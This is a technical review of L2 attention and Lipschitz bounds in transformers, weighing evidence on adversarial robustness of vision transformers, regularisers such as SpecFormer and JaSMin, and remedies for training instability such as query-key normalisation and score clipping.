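The tests started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them for 40 more epochs. Networks given standard training were tested against attacks with a budget of 2/255, and PGD took only two steps. Others were given adversarial training, which uses attacked images, and were then tested against PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. All the attacks were standard and not adapted to the defence. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD for ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer.

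| Dataset and training | Dot-product attention | L2 attention | SpecFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.0% / 31.9% | 90.7% / 18.8% | 96.5% / 52.9% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 78.2% / 14.1% | 75.0% / 11.7% | 85.7% / 27.5% |
| ImageNet, standard | 79.1% / 10.8% | 77.4% / 6.9% | 80.0% / 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 82.7% / 52.7% | 68.9% / 43.9% | 87.2% / 52.6% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 61.2% / 30.2% | 46.8% / 24.6% | 54.9% / 27.7% |
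| ImageNet, adversarial | 60.8% / 32.6% | 51.2% / 27.0% | 62.3% / 32.8% |

SpecFormer's largest gain, 21 points on CIFAR-10, is against a two-step attack. Under AutoAttack, the same network scores 10.4%, compared with 9.1% for ordinary attention. With adversarial training, SpecFormer's penalty makes almost no difference to accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy is lower with it.

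Adversarial training improves robustness far more than the penalty does. With it, the ordinary network keeps 52.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack with four times the budget, although clean accuracy falls by ten percentage points.

The AutoAttack results are hard to interpret because Hu, Zheng and colleagues don't state the attack's budget. A smaller network, ViT-S, with ordinary attention and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, scores 46.3% under AutoAttack but only 35.5% under 20-step PGD. AutoAttack contains stronger versions of PGD, so at equal budgets its score should be the lower one, which means that either its budget was smaller or something went wrong.

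### L2 attention against dot-product attention

The same experiments compare L2 attention with dot-product attention on seven networks and three small datasets, and on ImageNet with ViT-B. L2 attention had lower accuracy under PGD in 19 of the 22 comparisons with standard training and in 19 of the 22 with adversarial training. The differences were small in most of the exceptions. The clearest exception was Swin-Ti on CIFAR-100 with standard training, where L2 attention scored 29.7% and dot-product attention scored 25.0%.

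With adversarial training, much of the gap in accuracy under attack seems to come from L2 attention's lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B's accuracy under attack is 64% of its clean accuracy with either kind of attention, and on ImageNet it is 53% with L2 attention and 54% with dot products. With standard training on CIFAR-10, however, it is 21% with L2 attention and 34% with dot products.

These results are weak evidence about the attention formula itself. Hu, Zheng and colleagues trained each rival method by the protocol in its own paper, so training may have differed between methods. The pretrained weights may also have favoured dot products, which pretrained vision transformers normally use. The researchers don't explain how they carried those weights over to L2 attention with its tied matrix, or say whether the values pass through the factor A, which the global bound requires.

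A fair test would train transformers with L2 and dot-product attention from scratch, using the same recipe, and run the same attack on both at a stated budget. The two models would also need similar clean accuracy.

### A bound that depends on the attention weights

The bounds of Castin and colleagues and of *SpecFormer* use only the sizes of the tokens and weights. Yudin and colleagues also take into account where the attention goes. For one head of dot-product attention, they bound the 2-norm of the Jacobian at X by

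‖W^V‖ · ( ‖P‖ + 2 ‖A‖ ‖X‖² max_i ‖P^(i)‖ ).

‖X‖ is the spectral norm of the token matrix, and P^(i) is the Jacobian of softmax for row i. As in the earlier bounds, one term covers changes in the values and the other changes in the scores, which has a factor of 2 because both queries and keys change.

The new ingredient is an estimate of ‖P^(i)‖. If p₁ and p₂ are the largest and second-largest weights in the row, then

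‖P^(i)‖ ≤ p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂).

To prove this, let α be the largest eigenvalue of P^(i) and y its eigenvector. The first coordinate of the eigenvalue equation gives α = p₁(1 − p·y/y₁). The entries of y sum to zero, and we can choose the sign of y so that y₁ is positive and the other entries are zero or negative. The negative entries sum to −y₁ and their weights are at most p₂, so p·y is at least (p₁ − p₂)y₁. Substituting this gives the bound.

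For the weights 0.503, 0.248 and 0.248 from the first example of attention, the formula gives the exact value, 0.375. The formula in Nair's proof, 2p₁(1 − p₁), gives 0.5. In ViT-L, a larger vision transformer, the new estimate was on average 3.5% too high, compared with 85% for Nair's.

The estimate is small when a token spreads its attention evenly over many others or puts nearly all of it on one. It is largest when the token splits its attention equally between two tokens.

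For the whole layer, the new bound can be much smaller or much larger than the triangle-inequality bound, which ignores the attention weights. With 197 tokens, ‖A‖R² = 10 and ‖W^V‖ = 1, the triangle-inequality bound is 164. The new bound is at most 21 if every row of attention weights is uniform, but it can reach about 1,970 if even one row splits its attention equally between two tokens, because the formula applies the worst row to the whole layer.

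Such cases did not affect the outcome in practice. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the new bound was tighter than the bounds from Castin and colleagues and from *SpecFormer* for every head and layer of ViT-L. It was also tighter than both in the vision part of Qwen3-VL-4B, a recent model that processes images and text, at about 1,500 tokens per image.

### Training for flatter attention

Yudin and colleagues turned the estimate into a regulariser called JaSMin. Its simplest version (k = 0) finds the largest value of p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) across the rows of each head and adds λ times its logarithm to the training loss. Pushing this value below 0.1, for example, forces the largest weight in every row to be either below 0.113 or above 0.887.

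Another version pushes the k largest weights in each row towards equality, where k is greater than 1, so it favours spreading attention out. It doesn't work directly in models that generate text, because the first few tokens have fewer than k tokens to attend to.

The JaSMin tests used a pretrained ViT-B, fine-tuned without adversarial training, and standard attacks that were not adapted to JaSMin. PGD ran for 4 steps and AutoAttack for 10. The CIFAR-100 results are averages over three runs.

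| Model | Clean | FGSM, 2/255 | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT-B | 91.1% | 46.6% | 27.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| SpecFormer, λ = 0.01 | 90.1% | 44.9% | 28.1% | 12.6% | 3.1% |
| JaSMin, k = 0, λ = 0.01 | 88.8% | 48.3% | 32.6% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| JaSMin, k = 10, λ = 0.001 | 91.1% | 48.9% | 30.3% | 15.5% | 2.5% |

With k = 0, JaSMin raises accuracy by 5.1 points under PGD but only 1.5 under AutoAttack, and lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points. About nine in ten of the images classified correctly under PGD are misclassified under AutoAttack at the same attack budget.

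The best AutoAttack result was on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where JaSMin with k = 70 raised accuracy under attack from 6.9% to 12.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.0% to 96.4%. On CIFAR-10, JaSMin and SpecFormer both raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 2.1% to 4.4%, and SpecFormer lost less clean accuracy.

Yudin and colleagues also measured the norm of the whole network's Jacobian, excluding the patch embedding, at every CIFAR-100 test image. JaSMin lowered the norm considerably. SpecFormer's penalty hardly changed the mean norm, as one might expect if other weights can compensate.

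Their results also suggest that part of SpecFormer's original gain may have come from comparison with a weak baseline. In the 2024 tests, the penalty almost doubled PGD accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 14.1% to 27.5%. Yudin and colleagues started from a better-trained ordinary network, with 91.1% clean accuracy instead of 78.2%, and found a gain of only 0.6 points. Their λ of 0.01 is above the range that *SpecFormer* recommends, but smaller values in a separate set of single runs gave gains of at most 1.7 points.

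### Changes to the scores without a Lipschitz guarantee

Some recent designs change how attention computes its scores but don't bound the whole layer. *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) divides each key by its length but doesn't normalise the queries. This stops a token with a long key from drawing attention from the whole sequence, while the length of each query still controls how sharply its attention is focused. As with query-key normalisation, the values can have any length, so the layer has no global Lipschitz constant.

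The test used ImageNet and ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, with a standard training recipe and no adversarial training. The comparison includes *Elliptical Attention* (2024), which replaces the ordinary distance between queries and keys with one that stretches some directions. The SPSA attack estimates gradients from random changes to the image.

| Attention | Clean | SPSA | PGD | AutoAttack |
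|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | 72.5% | 47.2% | 43.7% | 26.6% |
| QUEST | 73.3% | 50.7% | 45.3% | 27.3% |
| Elliptical | 71.5% | 58.0% | 46.3% | 27.4% |
| Elliptical and QUEST together | 72.5% | 59.2% | 47.3% | 28.5% |

Here too, the gains shrink as the attack gets stronger. Elliptical attention adds 10.8 points under SPSA, 2.7 under PGD and 0.8 under AutoAttack. The main text of *QUEST* doesn't give the attack budgets, but an ordinary network without adversarial training still scores 26.6% under AutoAttack, which suggests a very small budget. In the original tests of *Elliptical Attention*, the gain under AutoAttack was 1.4 points, and a randomised control version gained 0.3.

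### Small gradients can hide adversarial inputs

PGD and FGSM rely on the gradient to find a damaging change. If a defence makes the function flat at the original image but leaves it steep nearby, these attacks may fail even though adversarial inputs still exist.

Dot-product attention can easily have a small gradient at an input even though its output changes sharply nearby. In the one-dimensional example with tokens x, 10 and −10, the slope of the first output at x = 1 is only about 0.009, so a gradient-based attack gets almost no signal. Yet moving x from 1 to 0 changes the output from almost 10 to 0.

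JaSMin with k = 0 allows this concentrated kind of attention as much as the evenly spread kind. Yudin and colleagues show that the training gradients for W^Q and W^K shrink in both cases because they contain the factor ‖P^(i)‖. The part of an attacker's gradient that passes through the scores contains the same factor, but other parts pass through the values and skip connections, so the whole network's gradient need not vanish.

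Vision transformers may withstand attacks better when their attention is spread over more tokens. *PatchGuard* (2025) sorted brain scans into five groups by how many tokens each token attended to in a vision transformer's last layer. PGD did less damage to the model's ability to locate abnormalities in the groups with broader attention, with and without adversarial training. This is a correlation across images, and the groups may also differ in other ways.

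One warning sign is a single-step attack that does more damage than a multi-step one. In the *SpecFormer* tests, a Swin network with LipsFormer's attention kept 35.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under two-step PGD but only 0.05% under FGSM, at the same budget. An attacker can use whichever works better, so 35.9% is no evidence of robustness. (The cause may be PGD steps that were too short, rather than misleading gradients.)

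Part of JaSMin's gain remained under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, so hidden gradients probably don't explain the whole gain. An attack adapted to the defence would be a harder test. Hu, Zheng and colleagues describe one by Lovisotto and others that pulls every query towards a single key, inside a patch of the image that the attacker controls. Neither their tests nor JaSMin's included an attack that steers attention this way through small changes to the whole image.

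### Low sensitivity can mean low accuracy

In the *SpecFormer* tests, two ConViT networks with L2 attention had exactly 10.00% accuracy on Imagenette after adversarial training, both on clean images and under every attack. Imagenette has ten classes, so a model that gave every image the same answer would get this score. Such a model would also be perfectly stable, because it ignores its input.

A network can lose less accuracy under attack than another and still be less accurate. After adversarial training on CIFAR-100, ViT-B with LipsFormer's attention drops about 10 points under PGD, from 21.7% to 11.4%. The ordinary network drops 31 points but still gets 30.2% right under attack.

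Too strong a penalty can also lower accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, JaSMin with k = 30 and λ = 0.01 reduced clean accuracy from 98.6% to 95.7% and accuracy under PGD at 2/255 from 45.5% to 36.7%.

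## Does L2 attention make training more stable, and what does it cost?

In small language models trained at a fixed learning rate, L2 attention with tied weights stayed stable at depths where dot-product attention failed, but accuracy was slightly lower. Most large models still use dot-product attention and control the size of the attention scores instead. This stabilises training but doesn't give the layer a global Lipschitz constant.

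### How a steep layer can disturb training

Training adjusts each weight using the gradient of the loss, and backpropagation computes these gradients from the last layer back to the first. If g is the gradient with respect to a layer's output, the gradient with respect to its input is Jᵀg, where J is the layer's Jacobian. A matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm, so a layer with Lipschitz constant K in the 2-norm multiplies the gradient's norm by at most K. Across M blocks of the form x + f(x), where each f has Lipschitz constant K, the gradient's norm grows by a factor of at most (1 + K)^M.

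Dot-product attention has no such limit on how much it can amplify gradients. At the tokens 0, 10 and −10, it multiplies the gradient from the first output back to the first token by 67, while L2 attention leaves it unchanged. Optimisers such as Adam divide each gradient by its recent typical size, so a constant factor of 67 would do little harm. A sudden jump is worse because it can make the next step too long. Kim and colleagues expected this kind of instability when some tokens are close to zero and others are large.

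L2 attention limits the growth only for fixed weights, and training can raise the weight norms quickly. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) show in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* that an idealised Adam step on a w × w matrix has spectral norm at least √(w/2) times the learning rate if the noise in each gradient entry is as large as its mean. For w = 768 and a learning rate of 0.001, this is about 0.02, so about fifty steps in the same direction could add 1 to the matrix's norm.

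The bound also doesn't cover the last step of backpropagation, from a layer's output to its own weights. For example, the gradient for W^V contains the averaged tokens PX as a factor, so it grows with the magnitude of the tokens in both L2 and dot-product attention.

L2 attention has one advantage that isn't apparent from the bound. For one-dimensional tokens 0, t and −t and a weight product a, the slope of its first output depends only on at² and never exceeds 1.65, however large a becomes. Under dot-product attention, the slope is 2at²/3 + 1/3, which grows linearly with a. But the theorem's global bound for L2 attention also requires the extra factor A on the values. This factor equals a here, so the largest slope becomes 1.65a and grows with the weights.

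### Eighteen layers on Penn Treebank

Kim and colleagues trained transformers of width 512, with 8 heads, to predict the next character in sentences from Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. They held the learning rate fixed, whereas in transformer training it usually rises slowly at first and then gradually falls. The table gives the lowest loss on the test text during training. The contractive models divide each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound in the ∞-norm.

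| Layers | Dot-product attention | L2 attention, tied weights | Contractive L2 attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 4 | 1.032 | 1.040 | 1.135 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | Failed | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 14 | Failed | 1.018 | 1.039 |
| 16 | Failed | 1.027 | 1.029 |
| 18 | Failed | 1.034 | 1.031 |

Dot-product models with more than 10 layers did not train at all. Both kinds of L2 model trained at every depth up to 18 layers, the deepest that fitted on one GPU.

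The extra depth hardly improved the predictions. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean probability given to the correct character was 36.2% for the best dot-product model, 36.5% for the best tied L2 model and 35.7% for the best contractive one. In separate runs with a tuned learning-rate schedule, an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network) reached a loss of about 1.0, and dot-product transformers with 3 to 5 layers did slightly better. So a shallow dot-product model with a good schedule probably predicted better than every model in the table.

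This is small-scale evidence from one dataset, and it doesn't isolate Lipschitz continuity as the cause. The fixed-rate comparison leaves out L2 attention with untied weights, which has no global Lipschitz constant. If those models had also trained stably with up to 18 layers, the distance-based scores would have been enough to explain the stability without Lipschitz continuity.

The theorem's proof uses inputs with a token at zero among very large ones, and these are also unlikely to explain the failures. These transformers apply LayerNorm after every skip connection, so each attention layer after the first receives token vectors of length about 22.6, unless the learned γ and β change this. Such inputs should therefore not occur. Dot-product attention can still have a very large Lipschitz constant on normalised tokens, but the constant is finite.

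A third difficulty is the size of the starting weights. In the runs with tuned schedules, Kim and colleagues drew the weights of L2 attention from within ±0.0028. By their formula, the range for dot-product attention was 11 to 15 times wider, depending on the shape of the matrix. An L2 head multiplies the tokens by four of these small matrices (W^Q twice, inside A, then W^V and W^O), so at first the attention branch adds almost nothing to the skip connection. Zhai and colleagues mention earlier work that starts such branches at zero to help signals pass through deep networks. If the fixed-rate runs used the same starting weights as the tuned runs, the smaller weights alone could have helped the L2 models.

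Kim and colleagues also compared the outputs of trained one-layer models on inputs with one token at zero and the rest random. The outputs of L2 attention covered about the same range as the inputs, while those of dot-product attention covered a much wider one. They attribute this to the large Jacobian of dot-product attention at these inputs. But an attention layer averages its tokens, and an average can't lie outside the range of the values averaged. The wider range must therefore come from the value and output matrices, so the comparison shows little about how sharply the attention weights change with the input.

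### What tying and contraction cost

In the runs with tuned schedules, Kim and colleagues changed one thing at a time, so we can see which change reduced accuracy. Replacing the dot product with a squared distance, with separate query and key matrices, gave very similar test losses. Tying the two matrices made the loss slightly worse.

Tying also removes parameters, which might have explained the difference. Kim and colleagues therefore doubled the width of the shared matrix from 64 to 128 columns per head, which restored the original number of parameters, but the loss stayed about the same. The drop in accuracy thus seems to come from the constraint itself, which requires every pair of tokens to have the same score in both directions.

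Making the layer contractive, so that its block can be inverted, raises the loss considerably more. At 10 layers in the fixed-rate table, the contractive model has a loss of 1.072, against 1.019 for tied L2 attention without the division. The contractive model needs 16 layers to reach 1.029, while the undivided model reaches 1.023 with 6. In the tuned runs, too, contractive models kept improving with depth after the others had stopped at about 5 layers.

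The distance calculation adds little running time. In the earlier five-layer timings, the contractive model took 127 seconds per pass over the training data, about 15% longer than the 110 seconds for dot-product attention. The contractive model's extra depth adds more time. If time per layer stayed constant, a 16-layer contractive model would take about 375 seconds per pass, compared with 165 for an 8-layer dot-product model.

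These timings come from an old version of TensorFlow (1.14), and current models use attention code heavily optimised for dot products. L2 attention can use that code too, because its score reduces to 2q·k − ‖k‖², which is the dot product of (2q, 1) and (k, −‖k‖²). *Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* (2025) uses a similar rearrangement, adding the key term as a bias to ordinary attention scores. The paper uses L2 attention to make scores reflect the lengths of queries and keys as well as the angle between them, rather than for its Lipschitz constant.

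### Image generators

Image generation gives a more direct reason to want a Lipschitz layer. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns only from the gradient that the discriminator passes back, so a discriminator that is very steep in its input gives the generator an erratic signal. Some GANs estimate the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images, and the formula for that distance takes a maximum over functions with a fixed Lipschitz constant. *ViTGAN* also cites a proof that a Lipschitz discriminator guarantees a unique equilibrium between the two networks.

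Training with an ordinary vision transformer as the discriminator produced sudden spikes in the gradient. To prevent them, *ViTGAN* used L2 attention and a modified form of spectral normalisation. Standard spectral normalisation scales every weight matrix to norm 1. The modified form holds each matrix's norm at its initial value, which was larger than 1.

They tested combinations of these changes on CIFAR-10. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. For the Inception score, higher is better. All these runs used data augmentation, and none used the final model's overlapping image patches.

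| Discriminator | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard spectral normalisation | 10.2 | 8.78 |
| Standard spectral normalisation and L2 attention | 168 | 2.36 |
| Modified spectral normalisation | 8.51 | 9.12 |
| Modified spectral normalisation and L2 attention | 8.36 | 9.02 |

With the modified normalisation, L2 attention improves FID by 0.15 and worsens the Inception score by 0.10, differences small enough to be chance. With the standard normalisation, L2 attention ruins the generator. *ViTGAN* credits L2 attention with more stable training. But its plots of gradient size compare only the full method with discriminators without it, so they don't separate the effect of L2 attention from that of the modified normalisation.

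Training improved when the weight norms were raised above 1, even though this also raised the Lipschitz bound. This suggests that a smaller constant isn't always better for a discriminator, and that it may be better to keep the norms fixed at a value large enough for the layers to remain useful.

GigaGAN, a text-to-image generator with one billion parameters, used L2 attention at a much larger scale. In *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) report that adding attention layers to StyleGAN, an earlier convolutional generator, often made training collapse, "possibly because" dot-product attention is not Lipschitz. They replaced the dot products with L2 distances and tied the query and key matrices.

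In the attention layers, they also scaled the scores down to start at about unit size, reduced each layer's contribution to the skip connection, and added weight decay. Any of these changes could stabilise dot-product attention too, so the finished model's success does not show how much the L2 distance contributed.

Neither design meets all the conditions for the global bound. The heads of *ViTGAN* lack the factor A on the values, and Kang and colleagues don't mention one in their description of GigaGAN's layer. GigaGAN's generator also has cross-attention from image features to words, which would not be Lipschitz even with squared distances and a shared matrix. The argument about GANs doesn't require a Lipschitz generator, but because of this cross-attention, GigaGAN as a whole is not a test of Lipschitz attention.

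### Growing scores and collapsing entropy

In ordinary transformers, instability often comes with attention scores that grow during training. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduces this in small models by raising the learning rate. Larger models diverge at lower learning rates. The scores grow because the query and key vectors get longer, not because their directions become more similar.

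Growing scores concentrate the attention weights. Zhai and colleagues measure this by entropy, which for row i is

−Σ_j P_ij log P_ij.

The entropy of a token's attention weights equals log N when the token attends equally to all N tokens, and 0 when it attends to only one. In a vision transformer on ImageNet, sharp dips in the average entropy coincided with oscillations in the loss. When Zhai and colleagues doubled the learning rate, the entropy of every layer fell to nearly zero, which they call entropy collapse, and training diverged.

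Such a coincidence doesn't show which of the two causes the other, so they also multiplied all the attention scores by ten while training another vision transformer. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, entropy collapsed and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, though with lower accuracy than an undisturbed one. The early intervention also pushed the curvature of the loss, as a function of the weights, above the level at which gradient steps start to overshoot.

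They also prove how low the entropy can go. If σ is the spectral norm of W^K(W^Q)ᵀ times that of XXᵀ, the entropy of each row is at least

log(1 + (N − 1)β) + σ√(N(N − 1)) β / (1 + (N − 1)β), with β = exp(−σ√(N/(N − 1))).

For 197 tokens, the minimum entropy is 5.28 at σ = 1, almost the same as for uniform attention. It falls to 0.09 at σ = 10 and to 0.000008 at σ = 20. Some inputs and weights attain this minimum, so modest growth in the weights is enough to make collapse possible. But the minimum doesn't predict when collapse will occur, because it is practically zero even in models that train well. For normalised tokens of dimension 768, the norm of XXᵀ alone is at least 768.

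As attention scores grow, the layer becomes flat over more of its inputs and steeper in the narrow regions between. In entropy collapse, a token gives all its weight to one other token, so softmax is almost flat and very little gradient passes back through the scores. Between these flat regions, two tokens tie for a query's attention. If they are at opposite ends of a ball, the slope there can be as large as the largest score that the head can produce. An input that lands in such a region would produce a sudden large gradient. Zhai and colleagues find high gradient norms during entropy collapse, which fits this account, though they did not check whether ties between tokens produce them.

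*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a paper about a model that makes predictions from tables of data, describes how growth in attention scores can reinforce itself. Attention layers that normalise only their input can add an output of any size to the skip connection. If a larger contribution from a concentrated head lowers the loss, training favours even larger scores, which concentrate the head further. In longer runs and larger models, this growth preceded abrupt jumps in the gradient and the loss.

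Attention can still concentrate in L2 attention. With tied weights, a token's score with itself stays at 0, while its scores with other tokens become more negative as the weights grow. Eventually each token attends only to itself, so PX equals X. The attention entropy is then zero, but the layer applies a linear map to each token, which is much less likely to disrupt training.

### Normalising, rescaling and clipping

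The most common remedy is query-key normalisation, which rescales each query and key to a fixed length before the dot product. According to *Small-scale proxies*, it let a model with 1.2 billion parameters train at a learning rate of 0.3. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) calls the method widely adopted in modern language models.

This remedy also makes attention less expressive, because a head can no longer use the length of a query to control how sharply a token focuses its attention, or the length of a key to control how strongly a token attracts attention. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* instead encodes length as the phase of several periodic functions. For example, the pair (cos ωx, sin ωx) has length 1 for every x but still changes with x.

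Govindarajan and colleagues show that normalising only the keys can be enough to keep training stable. In a mid-sized vision transformer with ordinary attention, the largest attention scores and the lengths of the queries and keys rose rapidly, and training crashed after about 20,000 steps. When they normalised the keys, the scores and query lengths stayed stable, even though the formula doesn't limit query length.

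Learned multipliers can bring the problem back. Query-key normalisation helped in the table-prediction model, but the layer then multiplied the normalised vectors by learned gains and learned scales, which could still grow together. The developers removed the gains and the per-channel scale, and applied weight decay to the remaining coefficient.

Zhai and colleagues change the way training updates the weights. Their method, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix W with

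γW / ‖W‖,

where γ is a learned number that starts at 1. The spectral norm of the new matrix is |γ|, so it can still take any value, but it now changes with a single parameter and no longer jumps because the matrix is wide. In a grid of eight training settings for a vision transformer, the ordinary model diverged in seven. With σReparam and no LayerNorm, all eight settings converged, with an average accuracy of 81.4%.

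Fixing γ at 1 turns σReparam into ordinary spectral normalisation, which lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 69.8% in the same simplified recipe. Training therefore benefited from smooth changes in the norms, but not from a strict limit on them. σReparam also stabilised translation models with 100 encoder and 100 decoder layers which, like the Penn Treebank models, applied LayerNorm after each skip connection. Dot-product attention therefore does not in itself prevent such deep networks from training.

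A third approach clips the scores by shrinking the weights that produce them. *Kimi K2* (2025) introduces a language model with one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any token. It was trained with MuonClip, an optimiser that adds this clipping step to Muon. If the largest score in a head exceeds a threshold, MuonClip multiplies the query matrix by η^α and the key matrix by η^(1−α), where η is the threshold divided by the largest score. This multiplies every score in the head by η. With a threshold of 100 and a largest score of 400, η is 1/4, and α = 1/2 halves both matrices. Kimi's announcement of the model said that existing methods, including query-key normalisation, had proved inadequate. Training with MuonClip on 15.5 trillion tokens ran without a spike in the loss.

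Normalising a key requires its length, which is hard to get in models that store a compressed version of each key and avoid rebuilding the full key while generating text. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) presents a way to normalise without storing full keys. It also finds that in an unnormalised model trained with a deliberately high learning rate, the largest score again rises rapidly before training diverges.

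Clipping has since spread beyond Kimi K2. *Motif 3* (2026) describes training a model with a check on its attention scores every 10 steps, using a threshold of 100 for most of training and 200 for a stage with texts of 256,000 tokens. The check adds almost no overhead because the attention code already tracks the largest score in each row.

Large scores do not always destabilize training, however. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a maximum score of about 4,800 in the already trained language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The maximum stayed within 1% of that value during further training, and clipping was unnecessary. The high scores come from attention-sink heads and their query and key biases. Softmax ignores any amount added equally to every score in a row, so a very high score does not necessarily mean that attention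 is very concentrated.

Clipping also does not fix every instability. In *Musec* (2026), small language models trained with MuonClip still showed oscillating loss at a high learning rate. At the highest rate, two of the three models failed to converge and the third ended with a much worse loss. Training remained stable with a method that limits the spectrum of the optimiser's momentum. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) also adjusts the updates, using separate learning rates for parameters according to how much they change the attention scores.

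### Is Lipschitz continuity the reason?

None of the common remedies in large models makes the attention layer globally Lipschitz. Query-key normalisation limits the scores but not the values. For example, suppose the tokens are (1, 0), (0, t) and (0, −t), with identity matrices and normalised queries and keys. If the first token moves slightly upwards, the second coordinate of its output moves 0.42t + 0.58 times as far, or 43 times as far at t = 100. LayerNorm keeps tokens from growing like this in practice, but it does the same for ordinary dot-product attention.

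Clipping still allows very steep layers, even on normalised tokens. In the earlier example, where 195 tokens split their attention equally between two others, moving one token moved the outputs 698 times as far. The highest score in that example is 100, so clipping at a threshold of 100 would not change the head.

These methods therefore show that stable training doesn't require a global Lipschitz constant. They don't rule out the weaker explanation that training fails because attention becomes too steep at the inputs it actually receives. For tokens of limited size, the bound on the Lipschitz constant of dot-product attention grows with the largest possible score, so limiting the scores also lowers the bound. Zhai and colleagues' intervention changed both the scores and the bound. The evidence for controlling scores and weight norms is much stronger than the evidence for Lipschitz continuity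 itself, because it covers many more models, at far larger sizes, and includes direct intervention.

L2 attention and query-key normalisation are also closer than they look. For vectors of length 1,

−‖q − k‖² = 2q·k − 2,

and softmax ignores the constant. As *EcoTransformer* (2025) points out, attention based on squared distance is then equivalent to dot-product attention on normalised queries and keys. Apart from learned gains, a large model with query-key normalisation already computes L2 scores with untied weights. It leaves out the tied matrix and the factor A, the two parts of the design that exist only to secure the Lipschitz bound.

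No one seems to have published a large language model trained with the full Lipschitz version of L2 attention, and GigaGAN may be the largest model of any kind to use tied L2 scores. A fairly small experiment could distinguish between the explanations for the original result. It would repeat the fixed-rate Penn Treebank runs with equally small starting weights for every model, and add two kinds of attention that are not globally Lipschitz: L2 attention with untied weights, and dot-product attention with normalised queries and keys. If both trained successfully at depths up to 18 layers, the Lipschitz constant would not be needed to explain the original result.
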